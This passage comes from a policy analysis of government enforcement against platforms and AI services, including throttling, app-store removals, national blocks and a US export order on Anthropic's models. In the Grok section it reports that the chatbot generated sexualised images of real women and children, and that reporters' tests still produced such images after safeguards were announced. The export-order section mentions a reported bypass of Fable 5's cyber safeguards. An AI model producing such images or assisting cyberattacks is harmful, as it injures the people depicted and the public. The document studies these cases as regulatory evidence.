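In 2026 Turkey extended the procedure to child protection, which is closer to the safety duties that a regulator might place on a model provider. *New Rules For Social Networks And Game Platforms In Türkiye* (2026), by the Turkish law firm Moroglu Arseven, describes the changes under Law No. 7578. Social networks may not serve children under 15, and must verify ages and give parents tools to control accounts. A company that fails to meet certain obligations faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, an advertising ban 30 days later, a 50% cut in traffic after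 three more months, and a cut of up to 90% after another 30 days.

For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the new 3% fine would be $3 billion, roughly 600 times the two fines of 2020 combined. If future platforms comply before the advertising ban, the fine will be the most natural explanation, and the effect of throttling will be even harder to assess.

The new duties took effect on 1 November 2026, so even a platform fined that day could not face a traffic cut before March 2027. Platforms have until 31 March 2027 to check the ages of existing users, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye implements social media age restrictions for minors*.

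Game platforms face a gentler sequence of a warning, two fines (the second of up to 30 million lira) and then throttling, with no advertising ban in between. *A New Era for Children and Gaming in Turkey*, by Gürkaynak, Yıldız Özgökçen and colleagues, puts the bandwidth cuts at 30% and then up to 50%, while Moroglu Arseven mentions only the upper figure. A judge has to approve the cuts. It is doubtful that a 30% cut would trouble a game company, because many online games exchange little data during play and a player would notice the cut mainly when downloading a new game.

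A separate telecommunications law subjects messaging apps to the harshest throttling, a 95% cut, but İFÖD notes that the authorities have not yet issued the detailed rules they need to apply it. A draft that Bianet described in 2025 would impose the cut on companies that went six months without authorisation and block them completely three months later.

The regulator is also changing. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Amendments to Certain Laws and Decree Laws (Law No. 7590)* records a transfer of powers to Turkey's Cyber Security Presidency on 31 July 2026. While the law was still a bill, Korkut wrote in *New era on internet* that it would move a broad set of BTK's internet powers to the Presidency, including access blocking and content regulation. The Presidency has already prepared the detailed rules on under-15s, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye sets rules for under-15 social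 media ban*. Platforms that spent six years learning what BTK would and wouldn't do will have to learn this about the Presidency.

### Russia and Twitter, 2021

Russia, unlike Turkey, provides a case of a government slowing a platform to make it comply. On 10 March 2021 the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, announced that it was slowing Twitter because the company had not removed content that Russian law prohibits. It said the measure covered all mobile services and half of landline services.

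Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, began measuring within hours. They obtained eight connections inside Russia, four mobile and four landline, and found that seven were throttled. On the eighth, which served as a comparison, they recorded the traffic from fetching a 383-kilobyte picture from Twitter. They then replayed the recording between the Russian connections and a server at their own university. Twitter's servers played no part in the replay, so any slowdown had to come from something in the Russian network. They also replayed a scrambled copy of the same size with every recognisable feature removed, and it wasn't slowed.

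Throttled connections settled at speeds between 130 and 150 kilobits a second in both directions. At that rate, the picture takes 20 to 24 seconds to transfer. The device enforced the cap by policing, which caused pauses more than five times as long as the usual round trip between sender and receiver.

The researchers measured the reach of the throttling with a public website where visitors could compare how fast an image loaded from Twitter and from elsewhere. Between 11 March and 19 May, the site recorded 34,016 measurements from 401 Russian networks, with large slowdowns for Twitter. The data show that the throttling was widespread, but not what share of Russians it affected, because people who thought Twitter was slow were probably more likely to visit the site. The results were also similar across internet providers, which suggested central control. Russian providers had previously carried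 out blocking orders with their own equipment, whereas Roskomnadzor directly controlled the devices that slowed Twitter.

The throttling was imprecise even though it was centrally controlled. The first version matched any address containing "t.co", the name of Twitter's link-shortening service, so for more than a day Russia also slowed reddit.com and microsoft.com, which contain the same characters. Roskomnadzor said it was slowing only audio, video and graphics, but Xue and colleagues found that one of the throttled addresses also supplied large program files that Twitter needed to run. One internet provider had to remove the new devices from its network to restore service after an outage, so its customers escaped the throttling for about two days.

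Twitter gave way over the next two months. On 5 April Roskomnadzor said the company was removing material faster but not fast enough, extended the throttling to 15 May and threatened a complete block. Twitter reported on 14 May that it had met the demands. By Roskomnadzor's account, Twitter had removed 91% of the content it had been asked to remove. In response to this partial compliance, Roskomnadzor lifted the throttling on landlines on 17 May but kept it on mobile networks.

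Two months of throttling, together with a credible threat of a block, preceded a large change in Twitter's conduct. Xue and colleagues conclude that Twitter's compliance "proves the success of throttling as a censorship technique," but the evidence is too weak for that claim. The 91% figure comes from Roskomnadzor, which had a strong incentive to announce a success. Twitter was also facing 8.9 million roubles in fines and, from April, the threat of a complete block in Russia. If the combination of throttling and the threat of a block worked, it supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that milder sanctions depend on the harsher ones above them.

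Twitter's concessions kept the service available in Russia for less than a year. Russia blocked it in March 2022, days after invading Ukraine.

### Russia, WhatsApp and Telegram, 2025 and 2026

Russia's later campaign against foreign messaging apps began with voice calls. On 13 August 2025 Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, which it said criminals were using to defraud Russians and recruit them for sabotage. Text messages continued to work. The digital ministry said calls would return once the companies complied with Russian law.

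In October Roskomnadzor acknowledged wider restrictions on both apps, which users had noticed first in the south of the country. At the end of November it threatened to block WhatsApp completely if the company still refused. The block came in February 2026, when the Kremlin confirmed it and blamed WhatsApp's owner, Meta, for not obeying Russian law. At the same time, Roskomnadzor tightened its restrictions on Telegram, which later came close to a complete block.

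The state was promoting a replacement while it made the foreign apps worse. The Russian internet company VK had launched a messenger called MAX in March 2025. A law passed that June provided for a national messenger, and from September manufacturers had to install MAX on new phones sold in Russia. The government also put MAX on the list of services that keep working when it shuts down mobile internet.

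This was formally graduated enforcement, since the restrictions grew in steps, the government named a condition for lifting them, and each step gave the companies time to respond. But a government that wants people to move to another app gains from the restriction even if the foreign company never complies, and it may prefer that the company doesn't. A company that suspects this has little reason to make concessions. The same suspicion would arise if a government throttled a foreign chatbot while promoting a domestic one.

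The companies also had less to gain from complying than Twitter did in 2021. Twitter could satisfy Roskomnadzor by deleting posts, but Meta would have had to change WhatsApp itself to give investigators the contents of messages, because WhatsApp encrypts them so that even Meta can't read them. Meta also had little Russian income to protect, because Russia had blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022. A company is unlikely to comply if a restriction costs it little money and compliance would require a major change, however carefully the government escalates the restriction.

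Estimates of how many Russians stopped using WhatsApp and Telegram differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Audience data usually count anyone who opens an app at least once a month. Traffic data measure the volume sent and received, which falls steeply when calls and videos stop working, even if people keep texting. Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to tell a stranger about a restricted app.

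An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose 100 people each move 100 megabytes a month through an app. After the restrictions, 80 still open it, but they send mostly text and move 15 megabytes each. Half of that travels through VPNs and appears to come from abroad. The audience has fallen by 20%, total traffic by 88%, and the traffic a measuring firm can place in Russia by 94%. If a survey asks which messenger people use most, the number who name the app could fall by half or more, because many of the 80 now open it only to check for old contacts.

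All of these figures would be correct. A regulator should look at usage and payments to judge the pressure on a company, and at audience size to judge whether people can still reach the service. Figures for MAX need similar care, because a preinstalled app or a registered account isn't evidence that anyone talks on it.

### What the same cap would do to AI services

Russia's 2021 cap of 130 kilobits (about 16 kilobytes) a second is a realistic speed for testing how throttling would affect AI services.

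Text uses very little of the capped bandwidth. Suppose a chatbot writes 80 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, and each token takes four bytes. The text alone uses about 0.3 kilobytes a second, or 2% of the cap. But a service that sends each token as soon as it is ready adds extra data, such as labels and formatting. If that adds 200 bytes per token, the stream grows to about 16 kilobytes a second and just reaches the cap. With 50 extra bytes per token, the answer would use about a quarter of the cap, and with 400 it would take twice as long to arrive as it would without the cap.

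The table applies the cap to other uses. The file sizes are assumptions, chosen as plausible round numbers, and the times leave out the pauses that policing adds.

| Use | Data moved | Time at 130 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Answer of 500 tokens, bare text | 2 kB | 0.1 seconds |
| The same answer with 200 bytes of packaging per token | 102 kB | 6 seconds |
| Coding request that includes 100,000 tokens of existing code | 400 kB | 25 seconds |
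| First visit to a chatbot's web page | 3 MB | 3 minutes |
| One generated image | 5 MB | 5 minutes |
| Uploading a long scanned document | 20 MB | 21 minutes |
| One short generated video | 30 MB | 31 minutes |

The packaged answer takes about six seconds to arrive, but the model needs about that long to write it anyway, so the user would hardly notice the throttling. The same throttling would make an image or video generator nearly useless for anyone who needs several attempts to get a good result. By Ericsson's estimates, a month's data at the Russian cap would take two minutes to transfer for the average Gemini user and more than eight and a half hours for the average Invideo user.

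Coding tools fall in between. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a job with 24 prompts in 15 minutes. If each prompt carried 400 kilobytes, the cap would add about ten minutes to the job, which would seriously annoy someone who pays for speed. The effect on spoken conversation is harder to predict. Compressed speech would fit under the cap, but lost packets are hard to resend in time, so pauses that a reader wouldn't notice could make a conversation unpleasant.

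The delay mainly affects people visiting for the first time. A regular user's browser has usually stored most of the page already, while a new user has to wait three minutes before typing anything. Throttling could therefore work a little like an unintended new-user freeze.

Throttling at this level would pressure companies that sell image, video or document tools to the public, and chatbot makers that depend on attracting new users. It would put little pressure on a provider whose users mostly type questions, and almost none on one that earns its money from business customers with servers abroad.

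Throttling is even weaker as protection, because dangerous text would still arrive within seconds. It would reduce the number of fake nude pictures an image tool produces, but a person who wants one picture of a classmate can wait five minutes, or much less if the file is small.

A government could set the cap lower. People read about 250 words a minute, or between five and six tokens a second. With 200 bytes of packaging per token, a text chatbot would fall behind its readers only below about 9 kilobits a second, about a fourteenth of the speed that Russia allowed Twitter. At 9 kilobits a second, the chatbot's web page would take about 45 minutes to load for the first time, and most new users would conclude that the government had blocked it.

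## Removal from app stores and temporary national blocks

Throttling would put little pressure on the maker of a text chatbot, and regulators have mostly used other means to restrict chatbots. South Korea had the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek removed from its app stores for ten weeks. Italy ordered OpenAI, and later DeepSeek, to stop handling Italians' data. In January 2026, three South-East Asian governments blocked xAI's chatbot Grok. In most of these cases the provider changed something, but it is much harder to establish that the restriction was the reason.

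### What a removal stops

Removing an app from a store leaves installed copies working, and usually the website too, so existing users lose little more than updates. Updates matter less for a chatbot than for most apps, because the provider can replace the model on its servers and old versions of the app will use the new model. Android users can also install an app from a file on a website, which most iPhone users cannot do.

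Removal from an app store therefore mainly slows a service's growth. This hurts a new, growing service more than an established one whose customers already have the app. It also does little to protect existing users from a dangerous model, since they can keep using it.

### TikTok's absence from American stores

TikTok's removal is the largest example. A US law passed in April 2024 gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion.

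Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores on the night of 18 January. TikTok, which had shut itself down that evening, resumed service within a day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Trump signed the order delaying enforcement on 20 January, his first day in office, but Apple and Google did not restore the app until 13 February, when they had written assurances from the Attorney General. For most of those 26 days, people who already had TikTok could use it normally. In early February, TikTok began offering Android users the installation file on its own website.

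ByteDance had not sold any of TikTok's American business by the time the app returned to the app stores. It gave up control of that business in January 2026, almost a year later and after several more postponements. The removal probably contributed little to the sale, because TikTok also faced a complete shutdown under the same law and the American and Chinese governments were negotiating over it.

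The case is better evidence about app stores than about TikTok. Apple and Google removed the app at once when they faced enormous penalties, and President Trump's promise not to enforce the law wasn't enough to make them restore it. A regulator that relies on app stores can expect them to be as cautious about restoring an app as about keeping it, so a provider that has complied may have to wait to return.

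### DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek opened its chatbot to South Koreans on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy only in Chinese and English. South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), asked how the company handled personal data, and DeepSeek conceded that it had neglected Korean law. The PIPC expected the necessary changes to take a long time and recommended a suspension in the meantime, which DeepSeek accepted (Fortune, 2025). The app was removed from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on the evening of 15 February (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025).

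The suspension kept some new users away, but it applied only to new downloads and so did not protect existing users. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that the PIPC advised people who already used the app or the website not to enter personal information. DeepSeek continued to send the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, until 10 April, 54 days into the suspension.

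DeepSeek made several changes while its app was out of the stores. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that on 17 March the company began letting users refuse to have their prompts used for training, and that on 28 March it submitted a revised privacy policy. It also fixed several security weaknesses and deleted a clause about recording users' typing rhythms, which it said it had never done. DeepSeek had claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had no age check at registration, and it added one during the inspection, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

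The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, find a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its policy in Korean. Such a recommendation isn't binding at first, but a company that accepts it within ten days is treated as if it had received a formal order and must report its progress within 60 days. DeepSeek put the app back on 28 April, 72 days after removing it.

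Inspectors had therefore examined several of the changes before the app returned, but the report on the deleted prompts was not due until later. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek accepted all of the recommendations. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports partial acceptance, whereas Christakis and Raj's *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a survey of regulators' responses to the company, reports full acceptance.

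The PIPC had promised at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the inquiry as concluded on 27 November 2025. The PIPC issued a finding that day during the final round of a competition for good public administration, an unusual setting for a decision on whether a company kept its promises.

In September 2026 the PIPC announced the results of another check, on companies that had done badly in its 2025 assessment of privacy policies. DeepSeek had published its policy in Korean but answered Korean users' questions about their data in Chinese, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). The PIPC recommended improvements and left the app in the stores. The fault was less serious than the data transfers, and OpenAI did no better in the same check, because it failed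 to answer emails that its Korean representative had told callers to send.

The removal probably sped up DeepSeek's compliance but did not start it, since the company had admitted its failings before the app left the stores. Christakis and Raj attribute its cooperation to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, South Korea's value as a market and Korean rules on local representatives. The PIPC's record was intimidating. It had ordered the destruction of an AI model in a case against the payment company Kakao Pay, as IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* recounts. The explanation about local representatives is weaker, because South Korea tightened those rules only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had made most of its changes.

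Compliance was also easy. DeepSeek had to translate a document, add a setting and an age check, and stop one flow of data. A month-old app that was losing new users every day had an obvious reason to comply quickly. The same pressure might achieve much less if the regulator wanted the company to retrain its model.

### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, that European data protection law did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. The company offered the removal as evidence that Italy had no authority over it.

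The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that the app was gone from app stores but the website was still open and existing users were still connected. On 30 January it ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately (Garante, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The order's effect depended largely on DeepSeek's cooperation because the provider had no office in the European Union, although the press called the order a ban.

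Christakis and Raj report that the order was still in force a year later. DeepSeek had added a European section to its privacy policy two weeks after the order and had appointed a representative in the European Union on 28 May, as the law requires of foreign companies that serve Europeans. But Europeans still had no equivalent of the training opt-out that Koreans received in March 2025.

DeepSeek probably appointed the representative more because of Greece than because of Italy. It had gone without one for four months after the Italian order, then appointed one a week after the Greek data protection authority demanded it. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results from specific duties that a company has either met or not. The Greek example supports their conclusion, although pressure from other countries had been building for months and the appointment required very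 little of DeepSeek.

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The commissioner used Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content and leaves the platform to decide what to do.

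Apple and Google kept the app in their stores and may have had a sound legal reason to do so. The commissioner argued that DeepSeek transferred data to China unlawfully. In a separate article, Christakis argued that the European rules on transfers don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, though other data protection duties do. A notice under Article 16 puts a platform at legal risk mainly when the illegality is clear without detailed legal examination, and it was not clear here. The companies also faced no fine for refusing, unlike the stores that carried TikTok.

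Usage and download figures for DeepSeek are weak evidence of whether app store removals worked. Christakis and Raj credit regulators with helping to keep DeepSeek's share low in North America and Europe, and contrast this with a 960% rise in worldwide downloads of its models in nine months. But those downloads were of open-weight models from Hugging Face, which a removal from Apple's store would not affect. DeepSeek's share was low across Europe even though the app remained available in Germany and few European authorities ordered anything stronger than an investigation. Europeans also had plenty of well-known alternatives.

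### App stores in Chinese and Australian law

China removes AI apps as part of a licensing system. Shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, Apple removed about a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store. Many were small developers' apps that passed questions to OpenAI's models. Apple told developers their apps lacked the permits that Chinese law required.

A developer could return by getting a permit, but an app that relied on a foreign model had almost no chance of getting one, because the provider of a public chatbot has to pass a security assessment and keep its answers within China's political limits. OpenAI did not offer its services in China and had no reason to change anything. The removals succeeded in controlling the market but gave little incentive to comply. Chinese regulators also act against domestic products. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration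 of China, the country's internet regulator, said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots built into other apps, in a campaign against misuse. That total combines very different breaches and does not measure how many products later returned.

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 provides specifically for removing apps from app stores, but in much narrower circumstances. It allows the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, to send an app store an app removal notice. The store then normally has 24 hours to stop Australians from downloading the app, and it can face a civil penalty if it refuses. Apple and Google treated Berlin's notice as a suggestion, but they could not do the same with an Australian one.

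The Commissioner can send an app removal notice only if the app helps people post the most serious category of illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, and someone has ignored a removal notice for such material in the past 12 months. This makes the app removal notice a second step, much as in the enforcement pyramid. But the test concerns posting, so it fits a social network better than an AI tool that makes a picture on one person's phone. It would not cover a model provider that failed to publish a safety report. The draft bill of September 2026 on apps that make fake nude pictures would fill the first gap but not the second.

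### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT is the clearest case of a restriction that a regulator lifted on stated conditions. The Garante issued the order on 30 March and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it was doing to comply. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training its models on personal data, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people.

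As with DeepSeek, the order was addressed to the provider, OpenAI, and prohibited it from processing Italians' data. OpenAI complied by cutting off users in Italy and refunding its Italian subscribers, so internet providers did not have to block the service.

On 11 April the Garante published its terms. If OpenAI met the main ones by 30 April, the Garante would suspend the order:

- It had to publish a clear notice explaining how it used personal data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT.
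- It had to base its training on consent or on what European law calls legitimate interest, and could no longer rely on its contract with users.
- It had to let people object to the use of their data and ask for false information about them to be corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted.
- It had to ask users in Italy to confirm their age before they could return.

The Garante set later deadlines for a proper age-verification system and a public information campaign. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, four weeks after cutting it off. It added a longer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a button for users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent.

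An outsider could check these changes by visiting the website, but they left harder problems unresolved. A child could still press the age button, a form for correcting false statements did not make the model more accurate, and the legality of the training data was still in dispute. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over its early practices, and OpenAI appealed. The Garante had ended the restriction after four weeks but continued its investigation, so it could still penalise the original breach. This gives companies less reason to wait for a restriction before complying.

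The restriction very probably determined at least the timing of the changes. OpenAI met a published list of demands just before the deadline, and it had shown no sign of making these changes for Italy beforehand. But OpenAI also had to consider the risk of losing the whole European Union, a far larger market, because other European authorities had begun asking questions and set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023.

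The same authority used the same kind of order against DeepSeek less than two years later and achieved much less. OpenAI had paying subscribers in Italy, a wealthy partner in Microsoft and a business that depended on being welcome in Europe. DeepSeek offered its chatbot free, reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, and suddenly faced regulators in a dozen countries. Christakis and Raj suggest that it may have assigned its limited staff to the markets and regulators that mattered most to it. Two cases are too few to tell whether money, staff or attitude made the difference, but they show that a well-designed order isn't enough if the provider can do without the market.

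### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

The Grok blocks were more directly about AI safety, because the governments objected to what the system produced. From late December 2025, users of the social network X, which belongs to xAI, asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Grok often complied, and the pictures appeared publicly on X.

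Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to the companies on 3 and 8 January 2026 demanding effective safeguards. It said their replies relied mainly on users to report harmful pictures after the fact. Indonesia was the first to block Grok, on 10 January. News reports sometimes differ by a day or so on when a block began or ended, so the dates below follow the governments' announcements.

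| Country | Block announced | Restoration announced | Basis for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | Written commitments from X, with continued monitoring |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | The regulator's statement that X had put additional safeguards in place |
| Philippines | Mid-January | 21 January | xAI's commitment to remove image-manipulation tools that had raised concerns about child safety |

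The blocks gave limited protection because none of the three governments blocked X itself, where people were sharing the pictures. A user in another country could also still have made a picture of an Indonesian woman, and it would have harmed her all the same. A national block can nonetheless help if most people who make such pictures live near the victim, as a classmate or former partner would.

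xAI made its main changes while the blocks were going up. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which did little for victims because subscribers could still make the pictures. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for subscribers or anyone else. It also promised to block the creation of such pictures in places where they were illegal.

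The timing is consistent with the first two blocks having forced xAI to act, but xAI was also under pressure elsewhere. The British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January and could impose a large fine or ask a court for a block. California's attorney general announced another investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission had ordered X to keep documents about Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia probably accounted for little of xAI's income, so the threat of losing Britain or the European Union may well have mattered more. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks could also have added to the pressure by showing other governments that a block was politically possible. The Philippine block cannot have caused the changes of 14 January if it came afterwards, though it may have led to the further promises about local image tools.

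The three governments also accepted different kinds of proof before lifting their blocks. Malaysia said it had confirmed that the safeguards were in place. Indonesia called its decision conditional and said it would test the measures and block Grok again if it found new violations. The Philippines restored access based on a commitment. Malaysia's block was the most protective of the three and the Philippine block the most coercive, judging by these conditions, but the MCMC apparently published no test results that an outsider could check.

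Reuters journalists tested Grok on photographs of themselves and their colleagues in the second half of January, after X had announced its new limits. They still obtained sexualised pictures in most attempts, including when they told Grok that the person had not consented. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their tests do not prove that the safeguards failed in Malaysia, but they do show that a company's announcement is weak evidence that its safeguards work. A regulator can easily check whether a privacy notice exists, but to find out whether an image generator reliably refuses such requests, it has to try hundreds of them and repeat the tests after every update.

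### Measurements of blocked AI sites

Outsiders can check some national blocks by testing the domain name system (DNS), which turns a website's name into its numerical address. Servers called resolvers look up these addresses for users, and a government can make them return a false address or none.

For *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024), Berger and Shavitt sent queries for 61 AI-related domains to more than 850,000 resolvers worldwide in March and April 2024. They checked whether each answer belonged to the right network and ignored failures that lasted less than a day. They found significant blocking only in China and Russia.

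In China, Berger and Shavitt found 14 domains that appeared to be blocked, including ChatGPT, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. For nine of the 14, about 97% or 98% of the resolvers' answers were wrong, and many of the false addresses belonged to Facebook, Twitter or Dropbox. The other five mostly produced timeouts, which they traced to the settings of their own query system, so the evidence for those is weaker. In Hong Kong and Macao, almost every resolver gave the correct address for ChatGPT.

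China's choices look inconsistent, partly because DNS tests detect only one kind of block. The resolvers gave false addresses for ChatGPT but not for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Bard, and for several image generators but not for Midjourney, one of the best known. Another measurement project, OONI, found that Chinese networks blocked connections to Bard by a different method. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so it was unavailable there even without a DNS block.

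The same limitation would have hidden most of the cases above. When OpenAI cut off Italians in 2023, resolvers in Italy could still have returned the correct address for ChatGPT. DeepSeek's domain kept working after its removal from Korean app stores. A count of blocked domains is therefore a minimum for how many AI services a country restricts, and a poor guide to restrictions that providers carry out themselves.

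Russia's blocks were inconsistent. Berger and Shavitt queried more than 59,000 Russian resolvers and found only two affected domains, the page for Meta's Llama models and the homework site Course Hero. Several large networks blocked neither. At TransTeleCom, one of the country's largest internet providers, about 40% of the resolvers tested always blocked the Llama page, a similar share always answered correctly, and the rest alternated. The block on the Llama page may have been a side effect of Russia's ban on Facebook two years earlier. The page was part of Meta's website, and TransTeleCom's resolvers redirected a Facebook server name that it depended on.

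## The US order limiting access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In most of the cases so far, a government restricted a service within its own territory. In June 2026, however, the United States ordered an American company, Anthropic, to keep its two newest models from foreigners everywhere. The order was an export control, not a penalty, since nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking a legal safety duty. But it ended only after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and made promises to the government, so in practice it worked much like pressure on a provider that had broken such a duty.

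### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models,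 including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

| Date | Event | Customers allowed to use Fable 5 | Customers allowed to use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | General public | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Export control order | None | None |
| 26 June | First exemption | None | US organisations on a government list |
| 30 June | End of the export controls | None until the next day | US organisations on the list |
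| 1 July | Restoration | General public | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick granted the first exemption in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

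Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards and the reported weakness was in Fable 5. The government was choosing users it trusted, which was easier with a hundred organisations than with the public.

Access to Mythos 5 also remained limited after the legal restriction ended. From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give anyone access, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners.

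### How a partial restriction became total

The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic cut off their access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A provider can see a user's account and rough location, but neither reveals citizenship. A connection from Chicago may come from an American or a Brazilian student, and the order treated the two differently.

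Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic at risk of violating the order. If 50 million foreigners tried to use a model and the check stopped 99% of them, 500,000 would still get through, and each could count as an unlicensed export. Anthropic also cannot see who uses its business customers' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for foreign employees and contractors who might reach the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated workflows.

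The exemption of 26 June avoided most of this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff, so nobody had to check each employee's nationality. Anthropic might have kept some large American customers connected from the start under a similar arrangement, but the first letter did not provide for one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown certainly made the order more conspicuous, but the legal risk was a sufficient reason for it.

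The ban on foreign staff was harder to justify as protection. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, no earlier letter had been nearly as broad.

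Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. One concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the model's parameters, which are the technology, stay on the provider's servers. The Harvard essay compares this to cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has treated as a service outside these rules.

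The government's best reply is that a company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access may amount to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt compiled software, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

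Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government's position. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, found the authority plausible and suggested that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. The published letter, however, addressed the models and did not mention individual answers. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a leading AI model is the kind of technology they exist to govern.

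No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel it (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order of doubtful legality can therefore achieve its aim if the provider obeys within hours and the government withdraws it before a judge rules.

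Using an export control also left Anthropic without clear conditions for restoring access. The letter it received gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to learn through negotiations what would satisfy the government. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, published a list of what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return.

### The dispute about the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. In his account, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government used export controls as a last resort. Bove cites a Politico report that the company had resisted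 requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

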